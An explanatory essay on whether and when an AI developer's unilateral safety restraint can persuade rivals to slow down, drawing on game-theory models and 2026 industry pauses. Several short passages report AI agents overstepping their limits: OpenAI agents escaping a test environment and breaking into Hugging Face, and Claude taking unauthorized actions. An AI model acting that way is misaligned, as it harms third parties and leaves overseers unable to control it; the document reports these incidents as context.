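# How an AI developer can make its own safety restraint credible to competitors

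## What a competitor has to believe before restraint can influence it

Frontier developers are the handful of companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google, and they compete for the same customers and researchers. Many of their own staff fear that the models will become dangerous faster than anyone learns to control them. Any one of these companies could respond by slowing down. Whether its competitors would slow down too depends largely on what they believe about that company.

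*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a public statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier companies, explains why a company seldom slows down alone: each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories, who included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing everyone together. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who controls the pace of frontier AI, similarly warns that a company that pauses while the rest continue could lose years of work and its place at the frontier, and leave the world no safer.

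That prediction assumes that the rest do continue. A developer that practises unilateral restraint may hope that they won't. Unilateral restraint means choosing to go slower or more carefully than one could, without any agreement that binds rivals, and it need not mean stopping. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked companies to take enough time to make their models behave as intended and to secure them, with outsiders confirming it, but he did not ask them to halt training.

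### The forms restraint takes, and how much of each a rival can see

A developer can delay training, usually pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 at the earliest, though smaller research projects continued, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

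A developer can also withhold a finished model from the public, or release it to a few partners first. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had been in widely used software for almost two decades.

Limits on internal use are newer. AI models now help to build their successors, so a model can speed up the race before any customer uses it. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait after it trains a model that advances the frontier. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that, during the wait, the company will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Staff may still use it for safety and security work once the company has judged it safe to use internally.

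Finally, a developer can move people and computing power from capability research to safety. Anthropic shifted about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams in the summer of 2026 and set security criteria that each team had to meet before going back, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Computing power is scarcer than people. Serving customers, capability research and safety research all draw on the same chips, so giving more to one leaves less for the others.

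Of all these, a rival can observe only releases without anybody's help, and even then it cannot tell whether a missing product is finished and being withheld or is simply late. A training run takes place inside a data centre and is harder to observe. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the training of some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents came to light in late July 2026, but made this public only around the start of September. Competitors therefore had no public pause to react to while it was going on. A limit on internal use is harder still to observe, because people are using the model and the restraint consists entirely in what they do not ask it to do. Rivals probably hear about staff moves, since researchers change employers and talk, but probably not about how a developer divides its computing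 power.

Visibility is also a poor guide to how much a measure slows AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used the group's model of AI progress to estimate the effects of both of Anthropic's November measures. He estimates that the six-week pretraining delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues, though he thinks this slightly understates the effect. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are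 rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. Both can be right, because Amodei is describing a company's position in the race, while Lifland is estimating when dangerous systems will arrive. On Lifland's figures, though, the 14-day wait has the larger effect, even though a rival would find it harder to observe.

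### Is the pause real, and will it last?

The information problem is that competitors cannot see whether a developer is being cautious or secretly still racing. If a developer announced a pause but kept a training run going in a data centre that no outsider visits, the pause would look sincere to them.

The problem can arise without anyone lying outright. Commenting on StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining some models and be moving to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that an insider would blow the whistle if the company were using the announcement as cover to race ahead. That is a fair answer to the worry about a secret training run, but it works less well if the delay was already part of the ordinary schedule, because an employee would then have no plain falsehood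 to expose.

OpenAI wrote in an essay of 30 November 2026 that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, according to a summary in Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). Secrecy also makes it more attractive to abandon a slow pace of development, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), which analyses two firms that each choose how fast to develop while both face a common risk of disaster. When a firm's internal progress stays hidden for a time, it can build a larger lead before the other can respond, so each firm has more reason to suspect the other of speeding up.

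Suppose instead that a developer pauses sincerely but resumes after a rival overtakes it. It deceived no one, and an inspector would have found nothing wrong on any day of the pause. This is known as the commitment problem, where a developer that means what it says may later find it worthwhile to resume racing.

Anthropic's own safety policy is the clearest example. The company had promised not to release models unless it could guarantee adequate protections in advance, but dropped that promise in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made no sense while competitors were "blazing ahead", as Attack of the Fanboy reported. Under the new text, Anthropic would hold dangerous AI back "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, which quoted Axios. The original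 promise may well have been honest, but the new clause gives a company in second place little reason to slow down, because Anthropic would stop holding back once that company had closed enough of the gap.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, says that a company that wants to cooperate cannot credibly promise to keep up its safety standards without outside enforcement. That may go too far, since a company can also bind itself through its own governance or through promises that would be expensive to break. How well these measures work is an empirical question.

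The two problems call for different remedies. An inspector who finds the chips idle in December has dealt with the information problem for that month, but doesn't know whether they will still be idle in March. A company rule that makes it very hard to restart training reduces that later risk, but it doesn't help a competitor that cannot check whether anyone obeys it.

### Talk, expectations and two kinds of game

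An announcement on its own is what game theorists call cheap talk, a statement the speaker can make or break without losing anything. Cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker has no motive to mislead, as when two people who want to meet for lunch tell each other which restaurant they are going to. But an AI developer that intends to keep racing also gains if its rivals slow down, so it would issue the same announcement as a developer that means it, and a rival learns very little from hearing it. The pauses of 2026 were more than talk to the extent that the developers lost something by pausing, and Lotz noted that both Anthropic and OpenAI had acknowledged competitive costs. A rival would want to know how large those costs were and whether a company that was only pretending would have accepted them.

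Influence also depends on the rival's best response, the choice that best serves its interests given what it expects the other side to do. For example, two developers might each choose between racing and holding back, which means accepting delay for the sake of safety.

In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is best for each developer whatever the other one does, although both would be better off if both held back. Journalists used this label in the summer of 2026, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Taken literally, the label implies that a developer would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back. In an assurance game, each developer prefers to hold back if it is confident enough that the other will, and prefers to race if it is not, so a credible pause can change what the rival does.

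It is hard to tell from what developers say which of these games they are in, because players in either would welcome a binding agreement and so might call for coordination. Which game they are in depends largely on the size of the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing is the only equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour that neither firm gains by leaving) when the risk of disaster is low. At intermediate risk, racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria, and this is where each firm's expectations about the other matter most. At high risk, mutual restraint is the only equilibrium. A rival's response to restraint therefore depends on how dangerous it thinks racing is, as well as on how honest it thinks its competitor is.

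### Three conditions

A developer's restraint can influence a rival only if the rival believes that the restraint is real and that it will last. That belief must also change the rival's best response.

A competitor that doubts a developer has paused will plan as if that developer were still working at full speed. A pause can influence competitors only if they believe it is happening, so a real pause they never hear about is as ineffective as a fake one they don't believe. Anthropic's unannounced pause in the summer of 2026 may have been valuable for other reasons, but it could not have persuaded OpenAI or Google to slow down during those weeks.

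A rival might believe everything Anthropic says about its pretraining delay but expect the company to move at full speed from January. That rival would expect to face much the same competitor in the spring, six weeks behind where it would otherwise have been. For a company a few months behind Anthropic, that is a chance to close the gap. Anthropic has said that it will wait longer if its safeguards are still inadequate in January, so the length of the delay depends on a judgement that it has yet to make and that competitors can only guess at.

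The third condition can fail even when a rival has no doubts left. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled what happens when one laboratory adopts the pace that would suit all of them jointly. Its rivals slow only part of the way, and their responses depend on how the commercial prize is structured and "need not reinforce restraint". A rival also doesn't have to be greedy or reckless to press on. Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley, imagined a developer that gives AI roughly an 80 per cent chance of going well if it builds the technology itself in a hurry, and only 60 per cent if someone else in the race does. By that developer's own estimate, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely. When several companies are at the frontier, one competitor's pause still leaves others in the race, so a rival that trusts itself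 more than them may carry on for what it regards as safety reasons.

A rival's best response to restraint can also change for reasons unrelated to the danger, such as competition for recruits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice afterward. This is a chief executive's account of his own company's influence, and it is easier to believe of a practice that rivals can copy easily than of one that would delay them by months.

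Restraint that fails all three tests may still be worth having. OpenAI slowed its training in August 2026 after its own agents had escaped a test environment and broken into another company, Hugging Face, and after early evidence that a forthcoming model might reach the level of hacking ability that OpenAI's rules class as critical. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* sets out OpenAI's work on securing its research environments, monitoring its models' reasoning and advancing alignment research, which aims to make models act as their developers intend. Better security at OpenAI protects people even if it doesn't convince Google, but it doesn't protect them from a system that a less careful company builds. In Gan's model, a catastrophe that starts at any one laboratory wipes out what all of them stood to gain.

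## When believed restraint changes a rival's best choice

A rival that fully believes in a competitor's restraint still has to decide whether to race or hold back. Racing raises both its chance of winning the market and the risk of a disaster. The rival does better to hold back when the added risk of disaster, multiplied by the harm a disaster would do to it, is larger than the added chance of winning, multiplied by the value of winning.

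A rival deciding whether to race weighs the risk that its own racing would add. A company may think AI is extremely dangerous and race anyway, because it expects the danger to be almost as great even if it doesn't race. One developer's restraint can change a rival's choice only if it changes how much racing would add to the danger or to the rival's chance of winning.

### An illustration with two developers

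Two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and each would lose 400 in a disaster. All the numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates. If both hold back or both race, each has a 0.5 chance of winning. If only one races, it wins with probability 0.8 and its opponent with probability 0.2. The chance of disaster is 0.05 if neither races, 0.15 if one does and 0.20 if both do.

If the developer holds back, racing raises the rival's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8, which adds 30 to the rival's expected payoff. It also raises the chance of disaster from 0.05 to 0.15, which subtracts 40, so the rival does better to hold back. If the developer races, the rival's chance of winning rises from 0.2 to 0.5 when it races too, which again adds 30. But the chance of disaster rises only from 0.15 to 0.20, which subtracts 20, so the rival does better to race.

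The table gives the rival's expected payoff, which is its chance of winning times 100, minus the chance of disaster times 400.

| | Developer holds back | Developer races |
|---|---|---|
| Rival holds back | 30 | −40 |
| Rival races | 20 | −30 |

This is an assurance game. Both developers much prefer the top-left outcome to the bottom-right one, but if they are in the bottom right, a developer that changes its choice alone lowers its payoff from −30 to −40.

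A rival is seldom certain whether the developer is holding back. If it thinks the probability of restraint is p, its expected loss from racing is 40p + 20(1 − p) and its gain is 30. These are equal when p is 1/2, which is the rival's threshold belief, the probability of restraint above which it prefers to hold back. Raising the rival's estimate from 20 to 45 per cent would therefore not change its choice, but raising it further to 55 per cent would be enough to stop it racing.

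### When credibility doesn't help, and when it backfires

If the loss is 250 instead of 400, racing still gains the rival 30, but it now adds only 25 to the rival's expected loss against a restrained developer and 12.5 against a racing one. The rival races whatever it believes, so making restraint more credible doesn't help. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer would get 37.5 if both held back and gets nothing if both race.

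With these probabilities, a restrained developer can persuade its rival to hold back only if the loss exceeds 300, three times the prize. If the loss exceeds 600, the rival holds back even against a racer, so belief matters only between 300 and 600. The threshold belief falls as the loss grows, from about 0.71 at a loss of 350 to 0.2 at a loss of 500. This pattern resembles the one Fudenberg and Koh found at low, intermediate and high risk.

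The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, describes the race for AGI (AI that can match people across most intellectual work) as a prisoner's dilemma, a label that remains popular. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, disputes it. In the post's model, if all developers hold back, nobody builds the most advanced AI, so there is no prize and no danger. The race becomes an assurance game once the probability that the winner's AI causes a catastrophe exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the size of the loss. That threshold is 50 per cent if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, and 10 per cent if it is nine times as bad.

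A player's fear of losing the race doesn't appear in that formula, because a player who is sure the other has stopped cannot lose to it. But the fear raises the threshold belief, because it makes holding back while the other races a worse outcome. Two governments or companies that fear each other's victory may therefore be in an assurance game and still need a great deal of proof before either stops.

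Danger can also build up in a way that makes credibility a disadvantage. With the loss back at 400, let the chance of disaster be 0.05 if neither developer races, 0.10 if one does and 0.25 if both do. Racing now adds 20 to the rival's expected loss if the other developer is restrained and 60 if it is racing, so the rival races only in the first case. When the rival is unsure, it races if it thinks restraint more than 75 per cent likely. A developer whose rival is holding back because it suspects a race would therefore lead that rival to race by proving that it has stopped.

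This reversal depends on whether the first or the second developer to race adds more of the danger. If one careless project is enough to cause a catastrophe, most of the danger comes from the first racer, and a second company reduces it little by staying out. If a lone leader would take time to test its models, but two close competitors would push each other into skipping the tests, most of the danger comes from the second racer. The prize doesn't cause the reversal, because when two equals compete and one of them must win, racing improves a developer's odds by the same amount whatever the other does (0.3 in these examples).

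In 1985, Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer introduced two terms for how competing firms' actions affect each other. Actions are strategic complements if one firm doing more of them makes them more attractive to the other, and strategic substitutes if it makes them less attractive. When one petrol station raises its price, the station across the road can usually raise its own, so price increases are complements. When one oil producer cuts its output, the oil price rises and other producers have more reason to pump, so output cuts are substitutes. A developer that hopes to lead by example is assuming that restraint in AI is a strategic complement, so that its own restraint makes restraint more attractive to its rivals.

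Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can lead firms to deploy AI too early, to gain the advantage of moving first, or too late, because they wait to learn from their rivals' experiments. A firm that is waiting for this reason relies on others to go first, so it might launch sooner if they held back.

Experimental evidence instead suggests that developers' safety choices are complements, meaning that restraint by one encourages restraint by the other. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Their choices depended on what their opponent did, how they themselves had begun and their fear of falling behind, as well as their taste for risk. However, the participants were not running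 companies, and they would not lose everything if the imagined technology went wrong.

### Safety as the price of speed

In the illustration, a developer chooses between two speeds. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let each team choose a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Each team also has a skill level, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, μ. A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

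Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anybody's skill, even its own, which Armstrong and colleagues thought close to the real situation in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it. The cut also makes disaster more likely by ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway. With n equal teams, that happens with probability 1/n. At the equilibrium the gain and the cost balance, so se/μ = 1/n and

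s = μ/(en),

or complete safety if that figure is above 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A larger μ increases it, because skill then decides more of the race and cutting corners buys less.

The same tradeoff can help a restrained developer. Cutting corners is worse for a team when it is likely to win, because only the winner's safety matters. If a team learns that its opponents have become more careful, it can expect to win more often, so it has more reason to be careful too.

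The danger also depends on what teams know about each other's skill, and the model's creators called their result on this surprising. Their formulas give the following probabilities of disaster when enmity is 1 and μ is 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Its own skill only | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's skill | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance is always the safest of these states. When every team knows every other team's skill, the best team can stay ahead only if its safety level is at most Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. If it were more careful, the second team would gain by lowering its own safety and overtaking it. A team with a large lead can therefore be cautious without being overtaken. A team that is only slightly ahead and announces complete safety gives its nearest rival a reason to lower its own safety, and the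 rival is more likely to do so if it believes the announcement.

The order below the top row can change. At low enmity and low μ, it can be safer for everyone to know everyone's skill than for each team to know only its own. Adding teams can also reduce the danger when each knows only its own skill and skill matters a lot, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom wins against many others. Later research suggests that knowledge isn't always harmful. *Information Hazards in AI Races* reports, in its survey of earlier work, that an actor that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability, while one that learns it is far behind may give up the race and so lower the risk.

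All of this concerns knowledge of skill, whereas a developer that wants its restraint believed is trying to convey its caution. In practice, it is hard to convey caution without also revealing skill. A company that publishes test results to show how careful it has been also tells its competitors how good its models are.

### More competitors, and races that nobody should want to win

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

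The most encouraging formal result here for a developer that wants to lead by example comes from three researchers, two of whom work at the policy school UChicago Harris. According to the school's summary (UChicago Harris, 2026), if one company can convincingly commit itself to more safety and a slower pace, its competitors should slow down as well, and all of them can end up better off. In this model, one company's restraint makes restraint a better choice for the others. The researchers also see a use for a publicly funded AI project that puts safety before speed, in effect a competitor restrained from the beginning, partly because private competitors would behave more cautiously alongside it.

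The model also has a critical number of firms, above which firms race even though the expected value of achieving AGI has turned from positive to negative. According to UChicago Harris, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the market, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win. Similarly, in the illustration with two developers, each expects −30 when both race, which is worse than if the technology had never existed, but either would do even worse by stopping alone.

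*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different method, the financial theory of when to make an investment that can be postponed. Its "suicide region" is the set of conditions in which competitive pressure forces firms to invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by doing so.

These results help explain why the head of an AI company might warn about the technology while building it at full speed. Bueno de Mesquita adds that a firm may support regulation out of self-interest, because common rules reduce the pressure to give up safety.

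### What the motive to race consists of

Gan tries to estimate how much of the pressure comes from the prize and how much from each laboratory counting only part of the danger it creates. The model has three equal laboratories, each choosing what share of its computing power to spend on capability research during a "takeoff period". This period runs from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed it lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Gan borrows both figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and treats them as a scenario, with 25 per cent as a lower-risk case.

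Delay is useful in this model because safety research continues in the meantime. Gan adds up each month's danger into a cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A laboratory deciding for itself waits another month only if the same wait by all three laboratories would lower H by at least 0.083. At the start, a reduction of 0.083 would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 per cent.

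That hurdle has three parts. Impatience accounts for 0.0025, since later profits are worth less. Another 0.005 arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, which Gan calls the hazard externality. The remaining 0.075 comes from the contest, because a head start takes part of the prize from the other two labs. If a common rule delayed all three together, none would gain or lose ground, each would count the whole danger, and only the impatience part of the hurdle would remain. The labs would then take 69 months to make the same progress, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6 per cent.

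The 0.075 for the contest's part follows largely from Gan's assumption about how strongly a head start improves a laboratory's odds. Gan chose the value at which racing laboratories put exactly half of their computing power into research. At that value, a laboratory one year ahead of two level rivals wins with a probability of 55 per cent. The 0.075 therefore describes what would have to be true for companies to race as hard as the scenario assumes, and does not measure what drives OpenAI or Google.

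How much of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and a common rule each motive explains also depends on which motive is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap. Removing it after making each laboratory count all the danger it adds closes only 39 per cent. Each motive strengthens the other, because a laboratory that ignores two thirds of the harm it does responds more strongly to any reward for speed. In the 25 per cent case the figures are 69 and 20 per cent, which average 44, so the contest is on average the smaller motive. Under all these changes, neither motive alone produces the full race.

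In Gan's model, as in that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, laboratories race harder when they have more competitors. If the size of the prize is fixed, each laboratory uses 11 per cent of its computing power for research when there are two laboratories, 50 per cent when there are three, and 95 per cent, the most the model allows, when there are four. Gan assumes here that the industry's total danger at a given pace does not depend on the number of laboratories. If each new laboratory adds to the danger instead, each may use less of its computing power for research as others join, although the overall risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

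Gan also estimates how little the other laboratories slow down when one slows down alone. If one of the three cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, 0.06 per cent of its computing power, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, a reduction 27 per cent as large as the same cut would achieve if it bound all three. A milder cut, to 10 per cent, moves the others only to 46 per cent and the risk to 68 per cent. Reducing the risk by 18 percentage points would still be an enormous benefit, but the company that provides it gives up nearly all of its capability research.

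When one laboratory slows down, each of the others becomes more likely to win and so has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down too. But as a laboratory's chance of winning rises from one in three towards one in two, a head start also improves that chance by more, which is a reason to speed up. Gan shows that when one of N evenly matched laboratories slows down slightly, the reason to slow down is stronger if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value that each surviving laboratory keeps whether or not it wins.

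With two laboratories that limit is zero, so any prize makes restraint a complement. With three it is 3, exactly the ratio Gan assumes. At that ratio, a small cut leaves the others' pace unchanged and only a large one slows them. With four the limit is 8. A moderately valuable prize can therefore make restraint a complement in a race between two laboratories and a substitute in a race between four. Results from a two-player game may not hold for the present industry, where at least three American companies compete at or near the frontier.

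The benefit of waiting also depends on whether safety research makes progress in the meantime. If the research yielded nothing, delay would only prolong people's exposure to dangerous systems, and in Gan's calculations even a common rule would then slow no one down. A competitor that believes the pause is real but doubts that anyone is using it to make AI safer has little reason to copy it.

### Whose loss a disaster is

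Every result so far depends on how large a loss the rival counts when it makes its choice. In the models of Gan and of Fudenberg and Koh, a firm loses only its own future profits. Fudenberg and Koh remark in a footnote that a slower pace would be easier to sustain if firms counted any of the harm to society. Armstrong and colleagues also set the loss low, since a team loses no more in a disaster than the success it might otherwise have had.

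A loss of that size would be too small to matter in the illustration, where a believed pause changes the rival's choice only if the rival would lose more than three times the prize in a disaster. A company that counts only money can't lose more than it has. For its loss to reach 400 against a prize of 100, the people who run it must also care about something else, such as their own survival or everyone else's.

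Making the careless company bear the loss would not solve the problem by itself. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers that copy whichever conduct brings the largest gain. A careless developer works s times as fast as a careful one, but with some probability it suffers a setback and itself loses everything it has gained. When the final prize is large and near, developers as a group do better if all are careful once that probability exceeds 1 − 1/s, but care becomes the usual conduct only above 1 − 1/(3s). If careless work is 1.5 times as fast, those limits are 33 and 78 per cent. Between them, carelessness spreads even though it leaves the developers worse off, because a careless developer that meets a careful one and escapes the setback takes the whole prize.

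At the upper limit, care and carelessness have the same expected payoff against an opponent equally likely to choose either, so the threshold belief is 1/2. Han and colleagues report that their conclusions hold when the setback also affects the others in the race.

Legal liability could raise the loss further. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that it would help even against a failure that left nobody alive to sue. A developer about to release a system can't tell how likely a fatal failure is compared with a merely expensive one, and both would have the same cause, a system that doesn't do what its makers intended. Fear of paying for the expensive failure would therefore discourage releases that might lead to the fatal one. The argument holds only if there are courts and insurers that a leading developer takes seriously, and it applies more clearly to release than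 to research inside the company.

The heads of the leading companies say they take the danger seriously. Amodei and Elon Musk of xAI have both put the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more, according to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. OpenAI's Sam Altman has called it "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called it "definitely non-zero". The post concludes that cooperation should be possible by these leaders' own estimates, provided they regard catastrophe as much worse than winning is good.

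One commenter on the post doubted that they all do, because for the head of such a company, building very advanced AI soon could make the difference between dying of old age and living more or less for ever, which would be an enormous prize. The post's formula also assumes that a chief executive who stops removes the entire risk, since it compares building with a world in which nobody builds. With several companies in the race, stopping may remove very little of it. In the original illustration, the chance of disaster is 20 per cent when both developers race, and either one would lower it by only 5 percentage points by holding back alone. A leader can therefore sincerely put the risk at 10 per cent and still conclude that his own company's racing adds almost nothing to it.

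A rival that disbelieves the risk is harder to persuade than one that distrusts its competitor. In the original illustration, suppose the rival thinks each chance of disaster is half as large, at 0.025, 0.075 and 0.10. The added risk from racing is then an expected loss of 20 against a restrained developer and 10 against a racing one. Both are less than the 30 it gains, so it races in either case. Even a rival that put the danger at 70 per cent of the developer's estimate would still race. If it inspected the developer's idle chips and were certain they would stay idle, it would see an opportunity to race.

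Proof that a developer has stopped doesn't explain why such a rival should stop too. The rival may infer that the danger is real, reasoning that a company which knows its own models well would not give up revenue over an imagined danger. But it could equally conclude that the company is timid, or that its next model was disappointing. Evidence about the danger itself, such as a test result the rival can repeat on its own models, would bear more directly on its choice.

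## Leads, catching up and hidden progress

Most of the calculations above let each developer choose only once. In an actual race, a developer can watch its rival, fall behind, catch up and change its mind, and its willingness to wait depends on who is ahead and by how much. Fudenberg and Koh's model includes these possibilities. Each of two firms chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the level of capability that alignment research and public institutions are ready for, rises at a fixed rate, g, that is slower than racing.

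There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once it exceeds the threshold, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, meaning the chance of disaster per unit of time, may grow as capability moves further ahead of safety. A pause above the threshold doesn't remove the danger at once, because existing models stay dangerous until safety catches up with them.

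A firm's profit rises with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's at a smaller rate β. Two firms that advance together therefore both earn more, so each has a reason to hurry even if neither gains on the other.

### A leader that waits for its follower

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, the firm that is behind races until it draws level. The leader knows this, so it races to its preferred distance above the threshold and then waits until either safety or the follower catches up. If safety is far behind, the leader may never wait. Once the firms are level on the threshold, both advance at the rate g from then on, which is what "pacing" means here. If they draw level above the threshold, both pause, unless safety is so far behind that waiting would do them more harm than good.

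A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither firm can gain by changing its own, whatever positions the two have reached. Profits grow faster when both firms race than when both pace, by (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard of racing is lower than this difference, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. Permanent pacing fails because either of two level firms could race alone, face the same hazard as in a joint race, and earn at least as much.

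If its rival races, a firm adds (1 − g)α to its profit growth by racing too. If the hazard is higher than that, the pacing profile is an equilibrium and the racing profile is not. Between the two limits, both profiles are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1, g is 1/2 and the discount rate is 3, which puts the limits at 0.5 and 1. The hazard of 0.9 falls between them, so both profiles are equilibria. The leader is on the threshold with a small lead and considers slowing to the rate g until the follower catches up. If the follower would keep racing after that, slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the leader per unit of its initial profit, while racing at once is worth 0.3448, so the leader races.

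By the same formulas, slowing down is worth about 0.370 if the follower would pace once level. The leader therefore risks 1.5 per cent of its value for a possible gain of about 7 per cent, and does better to wait than to race for good if it thinks the follower is at least 17 per cent likely to pace. This threshold is lower than the 50 per cent in the earlier illustration because the lead means that the leader loses little if it waits and the follower does not pace.

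Faster safety research, greater danger and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain. Faster safety research helps mainly because a firm that keeps pace with it grows almost as fast as one that races. But when the hazard rises steadily with distance above the threshold, racing always remains an equilibrium at some levels of danger, even if safety advances nearly as fast as the firms can advance.

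### What a lead does for credibility

Above the upper limit, a leader in the model can provably gain by waiting for a while, even against a rival that never slows down, because the leader's own speed determines the danger and it has some lead to give up. A rival that knew this would not need to trust the leader's intentions, because waiting would be in the leader's own interest. Between the limits, waiting still leaves the leader worse off unless the follower responds, though only slightly in the example.

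The leader can wait without giving up much only while its lead lasts, and what it does afterwards matters more. Anthropic's safety policy, as revised in February 2026, promises restraint only while the company believes that it has a significant lead. In the pacing profile, by contrast, the leader keeps to the slower pace after the follower has caught up. A leader that plans to race again once the follower catches up is planning something close to the failed slowdown in the example, which doesn't benefit even the leader. This suggests that a promise about what the leader will do after losing its lead would be worth more to a follower than a promise to wait while ahead, although this is an inference, because the model contains no company policies.

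A follower has less influence than a leader. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, danger depends only on the more capable firm, so a follower that slows down doesn't reduce it. They add that a slower follower would make waiting less attractive to the leader. These conclusions follow from how they define danger and may not hold for real companies. In Gan's model, every laboratory's speed adds to the danger, and a company in third place could presumably still release a harmful system or let someone steal it.

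The evidence is mixed on whether a pause that shrinks a lead encourages the follower to race harder. It comes from models in which a competitor can go faster by giving up safety. Fudenberg and Koh's model doesn't show this effect, because its follower goes at full speed however large the gap is. Once the follower draws level, the two firms can start pacing together.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

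So far, both firms have known exactly how capable the other is. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm keeps a new model internal for a fixed time, L, before deploying it. Until deployment, the rival can't see the model, and the model earns no profits and creates no danger. A firm that secretly speeds up gains a lead of (1 − g)L before the other can respond.

The table shows the results with the numbers from the example and a hazard that is constant above the threshold.

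| Hazard | Progress visible at once | Progress hidden for a time L |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing is an equilibrium, permanent pacing is not | No pacing, however short L is |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Both are equilibria | Pacing only if L is short enough |
| Above 1 | Pacing is an equilibrium, the racing profile is not | Pacing possible for any L |

In the middle row, each firm paces as long as everything it observes is consistent with the other pacing, and otherwise races. Fear of starting a race keeps both firms pacing, but the fear weakens as the delay L grows, because a firm caught late has already secured its lead. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, the longest delay that still allows pacing is about 0.61 units of time at a hazard of 0.9 and only 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6. The units are arbitrary, but firms can tolerate a delay about seven times longer in the more dangerous case.

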